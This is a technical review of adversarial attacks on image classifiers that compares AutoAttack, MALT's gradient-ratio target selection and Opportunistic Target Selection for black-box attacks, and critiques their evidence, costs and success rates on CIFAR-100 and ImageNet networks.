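On most networks, targeted APGD alone breaks nearly every image that the full AutoAttack set breaks. On Croce and Hein's 1,000 ImageNet images, the other three attacks together broke just one that targeted APGD had missed. On 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at the usual budget of 8/255, its result was within 0.3 points of the full set's. The other attacks are useful mainly on unusual networks. On one that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, FAB failed on every image, but Square Attack did much better than either version of APGD.

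### Still the usual test

RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models, uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a specific defense, in case new defenses overfit to AutoAttack.

Papers from 2026 follow the same practice. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which they call a reliable assessment. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs only the two APGD attacks and Square Attack, on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, to save computation, and reports accuracies about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's.

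Earlier work cited in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution, but these criticisms don't concern its choice of target classes.

### MALT's rule

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir describe MALT in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024). The attack has four steps:

1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
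2. For each class $k$, compute $\Delta_k / \|\nabla g_k(x_0) - \nabla g_y(x_0)\|$.
3. Run APGD toward the nine classes with the smallest ratios, starting with the smallest.
4. Stop at the first success.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* objects in its slides to ranking classes by score because this ignores the "slope" of the function. DeepFool and FAB account for the slope but recompute the ratio at every step. MALT computes it once, then runs a full attack on each target, as MultiTargeted does. On ImageNet, computing the ratio once needs far fewer gradients, with 100 extra per image instead of one for every class at every step.

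The limit of 100 candidates matters only on ImageNet, because CIFAR-100 has just 99 wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, nine targets already cover every wrong class, so the ratio could change only the order of the attacks. Melamed and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 results.

The MALT paper derives the ratio for L2 perturbations but tests it only with L-infinity budgets, for which the exact rule for a linear model divides by the L1 norm instead. It doesn't compare the two rules. Their rankings may be nearly the same in practice if the gradient differences for most rivals are spread over the pixels in a similar way, but using the L1 norm would take no more computation.

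### Almost linear at medium distances

Computing the ratio once makes sense only if the gradients at the original image still describe the network at the distance where an attack succeeds. Melamed and colleagues distinguish three scales. Very close to an image no ReLU unit switches, so the network is exactly linear. Far away it is highly nonlinear. In between is what they call the mesoscopic scale, the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial examples, and there they argue that networks are almost linear. In their definition, the relative change in the gradient,

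$$\alpha = \frac{\|\nabla N(x_0 + v) - \nabla N(x_0)\|}{\|\nabla N(x_0)\|},$$

goes to zero as the number of input values $d$ grows, for any perturbation $v$ whose length becomes negligible compared with $\sqrt{d}$. Here $N$ is the network's output.

They prove a version of this for a much simpler network than the ones they attack. It has two layers and a single output, and training changes only the first layer. Its activation function is smooth, with a slope that is always at least a positive constant $\beta$, which rules out ReLU. The training data lie in a linear subspace that leaves a good share of the dimensions unused, and the theorem covers only perturbations perpendicular to that subspace.

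The proof uses the fact that gradient descent changes each first-layer unit's weights only by adding multiples of training images. The part of the weights at right angles to the data therefore keeps its random initial values. In those directions, the network still behaves much like a random one, and its gradient is a sum of many small random contributions whose changes largely cancel.

This gives limited support to the targeting rule. A network with one output has no rival classes to rank, so the theorem concerns the stability of one gradient, not the order of many ratios. The argument about the weights also fails under adversarial training, because the perturbed training images leave the subspace. MALT's experiments all use the kind of robust models that adversarial training produces.

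The condition on length is a problem too. An L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ allows perturbations of L2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is a fixed fraction of $\sqrt{d}$ however large the image is. At that length, the theorem's limit on the change in the gradient is at least about

$$20\,L\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(m/\delta)},$$

where $L$ bounds how quickly the activation's slope can change, $m$ is the number of hidden units and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. With $L = 1$, the ImageNet budget of 4/255, 150,000 hidden units and $\delta = 0.05$, it comes to 1.2. The theorem guarantees that the gradient itself has a length of only about $\beta$, which is below 1 for the smoothed leaky ReLU that Melamed and colleagues give as an example. So for these budgets, the proof allows the gradient to change completely, and larger images don't help.

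The measurements on real networks are better evidence. Melamed and colleagues took one CIFAR-100 network and one ImageNet network, moved each test image to the edge of the budget in 100 equal steps, and recorded $\alpha$ along the way. The gradient hardly changed when the image moved in random directions. When the image moved along its own gradient, the change per step was still very small, but the total change was larger. The gradient direction matters more because it is closer to what an attack does.

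The average total was nearly the same for both networks, although an ImageNet image has 150,528 values and a CIFAR-100 image has 3,072. They take this as a sign of near-linearity because $\alpha$ did not grow, but their definition requires $\alpha$ to shrink toward zero, which it didn't do. With only two networks of different designs, the comparison is weak evidence either way.

They also plotted the scores along paths to adversarial examples, and the curves looked similar to the straight lines predicted by the starting gradients. One of the less linear cases was an image that AutoAttack had failed to break. They suspect that the scores are less linear for images that are hard to attack. If so, the ratio is least accurate on the images where a better target could make the attack succeed.

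But MALT can tolerate a good deal of error in the distances, and even in their order, because APGD only has to reach one of the nine classes with the smallest ratios.

### Twenty-two more images

Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They used the 10,000-image CIFAR-100 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images, so one image is 0.01 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.02 on ImageNet.

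| Network | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images broken | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wang's WRN-28-10 | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 | 3.36 |
| CIFAR-100, Wang's WRN-70-16 | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-100, Cui's WRN-28-10 | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 | 3.43 |
| CIFAR-100, Gowal's WRN-70-16 | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 | 3.42 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.18 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.22 |
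| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.86 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.02 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.00 |

MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus 12 more on the four CIFAR-100 networks and 10 more on the five ImageNet networks. These differences are too small to change a leaderboard ranking. More surprisingly, MALT lost nothing by leaving out untargeted APGD, FAB and Square Attack.

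The CIFAR-100 comparison slightly favors MALT. APGD's results vary randomly between runs, so Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on each of these networks and kept the best value, but took AutoAttack's results from the RobustBench website. To guard against lucky runs, they counted an extra image only if the successful target was outside the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. This excludes gains from retrying a class that AutoAttack had also targeted, but five runs still give MALT more chances than one run would to reach the classes that AutoAttack leaves out.

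### Where the speed-up comes from

Melamed and colleagues explain the speed by counting passes through the network for an image that survives every attack:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, untargeted | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD, nine targets | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB, nine targets | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| AutoAttack, total | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |
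| MALT | 900 | 1,000 | 1,900 |

FAB's total is not a round number because it uses two forward passes per step and three more for each target. MALT's total consists of 1,800 passes for APGD and 100 backward passes to compute the ratios.

By this count, MALT is 5.1 times as fast as AutoAttack. But AutoAttack's second component, run alone with its usual targets, would need 1,800 passes, making it 5.4 times as fast as the full attack. Computing MALT's ratio therefore makes the attack slightly slower on a robust image. MALT's whole saving on such an image comes from dropping the other three components, one of which, Square Attack, accounts for more than half of AutoAttack's passes. Better targets save time only on vulnerable images, where the attack can stop sooner.

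The count assumes that forward and backward passes take the same time. If a backward pass took twice as long, the advantage would fall from 5.1 to 4.0. The measured speed-ups were about 5 on ImageNet and 3.5 on CIFAR-100. Melamed and colleagues attribute the lower speed-up on CIFAR-100 to its larger share of vulnerable images, which AutoAttack can often break before it reaches its slow components. That can't be the whole explanation if the pass counts are right, because both attacks spend most of their time on robust images, where the ratio should still be about 5.

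The better argument for the ratio is that it may make the other components unnecessary. Runs on the Swin-L network test this more directly, because they change one thing at a time:

| Attack on Swin-L | Robust accuracy | Images not broken |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, top nine by score | 59.94% | 2,997 |
| AutoAttack | 59.90% | 2,995 |
| APGD, best nine by ratio (MALT) | 59.84% | 2,992 |
| The same, with ratios for all wrong classes | 59.84% | 2,992 |
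| The same as MALT, but with cross-entropy | 60.52% | 3,026 |
| FAB, best nine by ratio | 60.64% | 3,032 |

Targeting the nine classes with the smallest ratios instead of the nine highest-scoring classes broke five more images. Adding the three other components to the score-based attack broke only two more. On this network, then, choosing targets by ratio more than made up for leaving out the other components, but those components added very little. An evaluator could have kept the old targets, dropped the other three attacks and gained nearly all of the speedup while breaking only two fewer of the 5,000 images.

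With MALT's targets fixed, switching the loss from the difference of logits ratio to cross-entropy lost 34 images, about seven times as many as switching targets gained.

Melamed and colleagues tested only networks on which gradients work well. The other components are still useful on some networks. On the one that keeps only the strongest signals, leaving them out would raise the measured accuracy by nearly 14 points, and a rule that ranks targets by gradients would probably be unreliable.

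### Which targets succeed

Swin-L labels 3,959 of the 5,000 images correctly. APGD broke 967 of these with MALT's targets and 962 with the top nine classes by score. Although the totals are nearly equal, Melamed and colleagues counted the successes at each position in the target lists and found many more at the first position when classes were ranked by MALT's ratio than when they were ranked by score.

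This is the most direct evidence that the ratio picks better targets, because both rankings were tested with the same network, images and attack, and no other component could make up for a poor target. It also explains why the totals are so close. If the score-based attack fails on the runner-up, it has eight more targets to try, which makes up for most errors in the ranking. An attacker who could try only one or two targets should gain more from the ratio, although Melamed and colleagues don't report MALT's robust accuracy for shorter lists.

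The MALT paper shows in detail two ImageNet images that AutoAttack missed. APGD failed on both when it targeted the highest-scoring wrong class, but succeeded with MALT's targets, which ranked 18th by score for one image and 52nd for the other. A class ranked that low starts with a large score gap to the original class, so its ratio can be among the nine smallest only if that gap closes unusually fast as the image changes. Extending AutoAttack's list to include the 52nd-ranked class would take about 50 runs of APGD, or 10,000 passes, for each image that resists the attack.

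Because a successful target ranked as low as 52nd, Melamed and colleagues checked whether a limit of 100 candidates was too tight. They computed the ratio for every wrong class on Swin-L, which more than doubled the number of gradients but left the robust accuracy at 59.84%. Considering classes ranked below 100th therefore doesn't seem to improve the list of nine. But the attack still targeted only nine classes per image, so some lower-ranked class it didn't try could have worked.

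### What attacking every class would cost

None of the reported runs attacked every wrong class, so we can't tell how many successful attacks MALT itself misses. Checking this would have been feasible on CIFAR-100. APGD takes 200 passes per target, so attacking all 99 wrong classes takes 19,800 passes for a robust image, about twice as many as AutoAttack.

Attacking more classes on CIFAR-100 would probably break few additional images. Gao and colleagues attacked all 99 classes, using a different attack, and found that the five highest-scoring classes alone kept 99.82% of the successes. MALT's largest gain on CIFAR-100 is consistent with this, since the seven extra images on Gowal's network are only 0.2% of the 3,234 that MALT broke.

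ImageNet is the more interesting case, because nine targets leave out 990 classes and successful targets can rank far down the list. Attacking all 999 classes takes 199,800 passes per image, which is too many for the whole test set. A sample of 100 images that survive AutoAttack would take about 20 million passes, roughly two thirds of what AutoAttack uses on Swin-L's robust images. This would show whether choosing targets by the ratio misses one vulnerable image in a thousand or one in twenty. Until someone runs this test, 59.84% is only an upper bound on Swin-L's robust accuracy.

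Other rankings might work as well as the ratio with less computation. Gao and colleagues tried re-ranking the classes by their scores after a short untargeted attack, which takes 20 gradients instead of MALT's 100. AutoAttack could do this with almost no extra computation, since it already runs an untargeted attack before the targeted ones. Re-ranking picks up classes whose scores rise as the image changes, while the ratio can pick out a class that the untargeted attack never moves toward.

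Melamed and colleagues suggest a second-order approximation of the network as a possible improvement, which would help when a rival's score rises at an increasing rate as the perturbation grows. In the earlier example where the gap is $1 - r - r^2$, it would give the exact distance. However, the attacker would need second derivatives for every candidate, and on ReLU networks these are zero wherever they exist, so the rule would have to measure how the gradient changes over a finite distance. For attackers who can't compute gradients, *Opportunistic Target Selection* is closer to re-ranking and fixes the target only after the attack has begun.

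## Opportunistic Target Selection: picking a target without gradients

DeepFool, FAB and MALT choose a target by comparing the gradients of the class scores, which a black-box attacker can't see. A score-based attacker still receives the probability of every class with each query. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) focuses on score-based attacks because they are generally stronger and harder to defend against than attacks that use only the label.

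An attacker can rank the wrong classes by their probabilities, but can't tell from those alone how fast each class would gain. One way to find out is to change one pixel value at a time and record how the probabilities respond. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) calculate in *Prior Convictions* that this would take 268,204 queries per image on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. The same queries would give the gradients of all thousand classes, and with them the ratio. But black-box attackers usually work with a limit of about 10,000 queries, because each one takes time and may cost money. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) reported in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that Google charged $1.50 for 1,000 image queries. At that price, 10,000 queries would have cost $15, and one full set of gradients about $400.

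SimBA, an attack by Guo and colleagues, uses no gradients. It picks a random direction, such as a single pixel or a wave pattern, from a fixed list and adds a small amount of it to the image. SimBA keeps the change if the original class's probability falls, and otherwise tries subtracting the same amount. Each direction takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is also a random search. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes that use the full L-infinity budget. Then it recolors randomly placed squares, which shrink as the attack goes on, and keeps each change that lowers the loss. The third attack, Bandits (Ilyas and colleagues), keeps a running estimate of the gradient and updates it every few queries. This works because gradients are very similar at successive steps and at neighboring pixels.

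### Class drift

In *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), Florent Tariolle and Florian Yger study attacks that only lower the original class's probability. SimBA works this way, and so does Square Attack when it uses cross-entropy instead of its usual margin loss. Neither attack's objective controls which wrong class gains the lost probability.

Suppose the original class has a probability of 0.5 and the runner-up has 0.2, and a change to the image lowers the original class to 0.3. If the runner-up gains all the difference, it rises to 0.4 and the label changes. If the runner-up shares it equally with nine other wrong classes, it rises only to 0.22 and the label stays the same. SimBA treats the two changes as equally good.

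Tariolle and Yger use the term class drift for an attack that moves toward one wrong class, then another, and wastes queries on classes it later abandons. To avoid this, they run the attack as usual for a few iterations, find the wrong class with the highest probability, and keep it as the target for the rest of the run, raising its probability. Any wrong label still counts as a success.

The paper recommends switching after a fixed number of iterations, and found no significant difference between switching after 5 iterations and after 500. The main experiments used a more elaborate rule that waits until the same wrong class has led for a set number of accepted changes in a row: 10 for SimBA, 8 for Square Attack and 15 for Bandits. SimBA typically locked onto a target after about 12 iterations and Square Attack after 141.

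The method resembles the white-box attack of Antoniou and colleagues, which starts with cross-entropy and then switches to the margin loss. But their attack uses cross-entropy for half the run, and it can still change targets after the switch.

### The gains are mostly on one network

Tariolle and Yger tested five standard ImageNet networks on 100 images each, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. SimBA and Square Attack had 10,000 iterations per image, and Bandits had 5,000. Each attack ran in three modes (untargeted, locked and oracle), for 4,500 runs in all. From the start, the oracle mode targeted the class that the untargeted run had reached. Square Attack, with cross-entropy loss, succeeded on every image in all three modes on every network except ResNet-50. The table gives the success rates of the other two attacks in percent, in the order untargeted, locked, oracle, starting with the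 network that was hardest for SimBA.

| Network | SimBA | Bandits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43, 70, 70 | 25, 24, 25 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46, 52, 51 | 28, 24, 25 |
| AlexNet | 77, 78, 78 | 47, 46, 47 |
| VGG-16 | 84, 85, 89 | 49, 41, 43 |
| ResNet-18 | 85, 90, 93 | 37, 35, 33 |

On ResNet-50, locking raised SimBA's success rate from 43% to 70% and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%, just below the 95% that Square Attack reached with the oracle's target. ResNet-50 accounts for 27 of SimBA's 40 extra successes and all 13 of Square Attack's. Square Attack had no room to improve on the other four networks. SimBA could have improved on ViT-B/16 but succeeded on only six more images there.

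The main experiment used a single random seed. A separate check with five seeds found significant gains for both attacks every time, but it covered only ResNet-50. The evidence that locking helps is therefore strong for ResNet-50 but much weaker for the other models.

Locking reduced SimBA's iterations less than its success rates might suggest. With each failure counted as 10,000 iterations, SimBA's average over all five networks fell by only 4.8%, from 5,426 to 5,164. If the other runs took as long as before, the 40 extra successes took about 6,700 iterations on average, so an attacker with a much smaller limit would probably have achieved few of them. Square Attack's average fell by 29.5%, from 1,076 to 759.

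### Attacks that gained nothing

Bandits did slightly worse with a fixed target, although none of the differences was significant. Tariolle and Yger conclude that estimating the gradient already gives the attack a direction. But that direction is for changing the pixels and does not fix a target class, so an attack that follows the gradient of cross-entropy can still spread the probability among many wrong classes.

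Bandits also performed poorly here in every mode. It failed on 75% of the ResNet-50 images, while Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a failure rate of 1.4% on the same kind of network. They allowed it twice as many queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05, about 1.6 times as large, which may explain much of the difference. Still, we can learn little about the choice of target from an attack that runs out of queries on most images whatever its target.

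The test with the margin loss is more informative. Tariolle and Yger ran Square Attack on ResNet-50 with a limit of 15,000 iterations and changed only the loss and the targeting:

| Loss and target | Success rate | Median iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% | 335 |
| Cross-entropy, locked | 98.0% | 756 |
| Cross-entropy, oracle | 99.0% | 640 |
| Margin loss, untargeted | 98.7% | 366 |
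| Margin loss, locked | 98.7% | 396 |

Locking the target class made cross-entropy perform nearly as well as the margin loss, but it did not improve the margin loss itself, which already follows the leading wrong class at every step. Tariolle and Yger therefore describe their method as a substitute for the margin loss.

Opportunistic Target Selection seems to be a slower substitute for the margin loss. The paper attributes the rise in the median from 335 to 756 to extra successes on difficult images. But the margin loss succeeded about as often with a median of only 366, so difficult images alone don't explain the rise. The comparison is a little uncertain because 98.7% cannot be a share of 100 images, and the rows may cover different image sets.

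This may be because the locked attack maximizes the target's probability, which also means keeping the probability of every other wrong class low. An attacker could lock onto the same target and minimize only the gap between it and the original class, as MultiTargeted does, but Tariolle and Yger didn't try this.

They argue that attackers can't always switch to the margin loss because it needs logits, while many attacks see only probabilities. In fact, the probabilities are enough:

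$$\log p_y - \log p_k = g_y - g_k.$$

Softmax divides every class's value by the same total, which cancels when one class's log-probability is subtracted from another's. *ZOO* (2017), an early black-box attack, used this difference in its loss. SimBA could do the same by accepting a change whenever the original class's lead over the strongest wrong class shrinks. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) says score-based attacks typically minimize this margin loss, so many attackers already have what locking a target provides.

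### A random class, the runner-up or a short wait

Fixing a target helps only if the target is a good one. When Tariolle and Yger fixed a random wrong class as the target on ResNet-50, SimBA's success rate fell from 43% with no target to 14%, and Square Attack's fell from 81% to 53%.

Earlier tests also found that targeted attacks needed more queries. On Inception v3, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries to reach any wrong label and 4,584 to reach a random target, 23 times as many. On ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found that SimBA needed an average of 1,665 queries for any wrong label and 7,899 for a random target, and that its targeted perturbations were more than twice as large. Both attacks had higher limits in the targeted tests and reached the random target on every image. So a random ImageNet class is usually reachable, but often not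 within 10,000 queries and a tight perturbation budget.

The runner-up on the original image did almost as well as a target chosen later:

| When the attacker fixes the target | SimBA | Square Attack, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack, as the runner-up | 79% | 96% |
| After the leading class has been stable | 80% | 96% |
| After five iterations | | 99% |

On ResNet-50, the class SimBA locked onto was the original runner-up in every run, because a few small changes did not alter the class ranking. Its improvement from 43% to 70% in the main experiment therefore reflects the simplest rule, which is to target the runner-up. The difference between 79% and 80% can't come from a better target, so it must come from the first few iterations.

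Square Attack disturbs the ranking more, since its stripes change the whole image at once. It locked onto the original runner-up in only 64% of runs. Waiting five iterations raised its success rate from 96% to 99%, possibly because the stripes and first squares reveal a better target. But the gain amounts to only three images, and Tariolle and Yger don't report repeating this comparison with other seeds. Five iterations are so few that waiting is sensible even if the true gain is smaller.

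The paper also doesn't state the iteration limit for these tests. It was probably higher than in the main experiment, where locking took SimBA to 70% instead of 80%, so the percentages in the two tables shouldn't be compared directly.

### The oracle is not the nearest class

The locked attacks nearly matched the oracle, but the oracle's target is only the class where one untargeted run ended, and that run may have drifted to a distant class. On ResNet-50, untargeted SimBA failed on 57 of the 100 images, so those runs never reached a wrong class. Tariolle and Yger don't explain how they chose the oracle's target for those images.

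They acknowledge that a target based on geometry might be better. In their experiments with SimBA and Square Attack, the locked class matched the oracle's in only 35% to 75% of runs, depending on the network, yet the success rates were nearly equal. This suggests that several classes were often about equally good, and an even better one could have gone untried.

After 500 iterations on ResNet-50, the average cosine similarity between SimBA's perturbation and the oracle's was 0.17 for the untargeted attack and 0.87 for the locked one. This confirms that locking changes the attack's path, but it doesn't show that the path is short. The runs also shared a random seed, so they probably tried the same changes in the same order, which would make two runs with similar targets look alike.

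Trying every target would show which one works best, but 999 runs of 10,000 iterations take about 10 million iterations per image. Even a shortlist of nine is poorly suited to this setting, because splitting 10,000 iterations among nine targets leaves about 1,100 for each, and locked SimBA needed a median of about 4,000 on ResNet-50.

The ratio may be a more practical option than the cost of a full gradient suggests. It uses only the length of each gradient difference $v_k$, and an attacker can estimate a length without finding the direction. If $u$ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, then

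$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v_k \cdot u)^2\big] = \|v_k\|_2^2.$$

Moving the image a tiny distance along $u$ and comparing log-probabilities gives $v_k \cdot u$ for every class from a single query. Fifty such queries would estimate the length of each $v_k$ with a typical error of about 10%, and would use 0.5% of a 10,000-query limit. Rounding the probabilities could ruin the estimate, especially for classes with very low probabilities. Tariolle and Yger had full access to their networks, so they could also have computed the ratio exactly and run SimBA with the resulting target. Either test would show whether this target succeeds on images where the runner-up fails.

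### No difference on two robust models

Tariolle and Yger repeated the experiment on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, using 50 images for each. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of the images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%. The untargeted, locked and oracle modes did not differ significantly for either attack.

Tariolle and Yger's explanation is that adversarial training leaves few images of medium difficulty. On the robust ResNet-50, the attack on most images either succeeded in fewer than 100 iterations or reached the limit without succeeding. Only nine or ten images took between 100 and 5,000 iterations, the range where a good target would save the most effort. The attack failed on 22, 21 and 21 images in the three modes, and these were nearly the same images each time. Tariolle and Yger call such images "genuinely infeasible".

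Those failure counts match Square Attack's success rates. The explanation can't be complete for SimBA, because Square Attack succeeded at least twice as often under the same size limit. Many of the images SimBA failed on must therefore have adversarial examples within that limit. Some of the images Square Attack failed on may have them too. All three modes use the same random search and often aim at similar classes, so they can easily all fail on an image where another attack would succeed.

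Steering toward the runner-up can also help against adversarially trained networks, at least in a later and very different kind of attack. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) alters an image while an image generator reconstructs it. The attack chooses the leading wrong class again at every query instead of locking onto one. Also steering the generator toward that class lowered average accuracy on four adversarially trained networks from 15.5% to 11.1%, or to 9.0% with stronger steering. But the images also looked less natural, and the attack has no fixed limit on pixel changes. The paper doesn't test steering toward other classes, so its results show that steering helps but not that the runner-up is the best target.

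For people who evaluate robust models, the main limitation is the sample of 50 images, in which each image counts for two percentage points. Changing targets on Uesato and colleagues' network gained at most 4.8 points, which would be two or three images here. MALT's gain was 22 images in 65,000 tests, which a sample of 50 would almost certainly miss. The null result therefore rules out an improvement as large as SimBA's on the standard ResNet-50, but not the smaller differences that white-box evaluations have found.

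Locking is also unlikely to improve AutoAttack, because its Square Attack component normally uses the margin loss.
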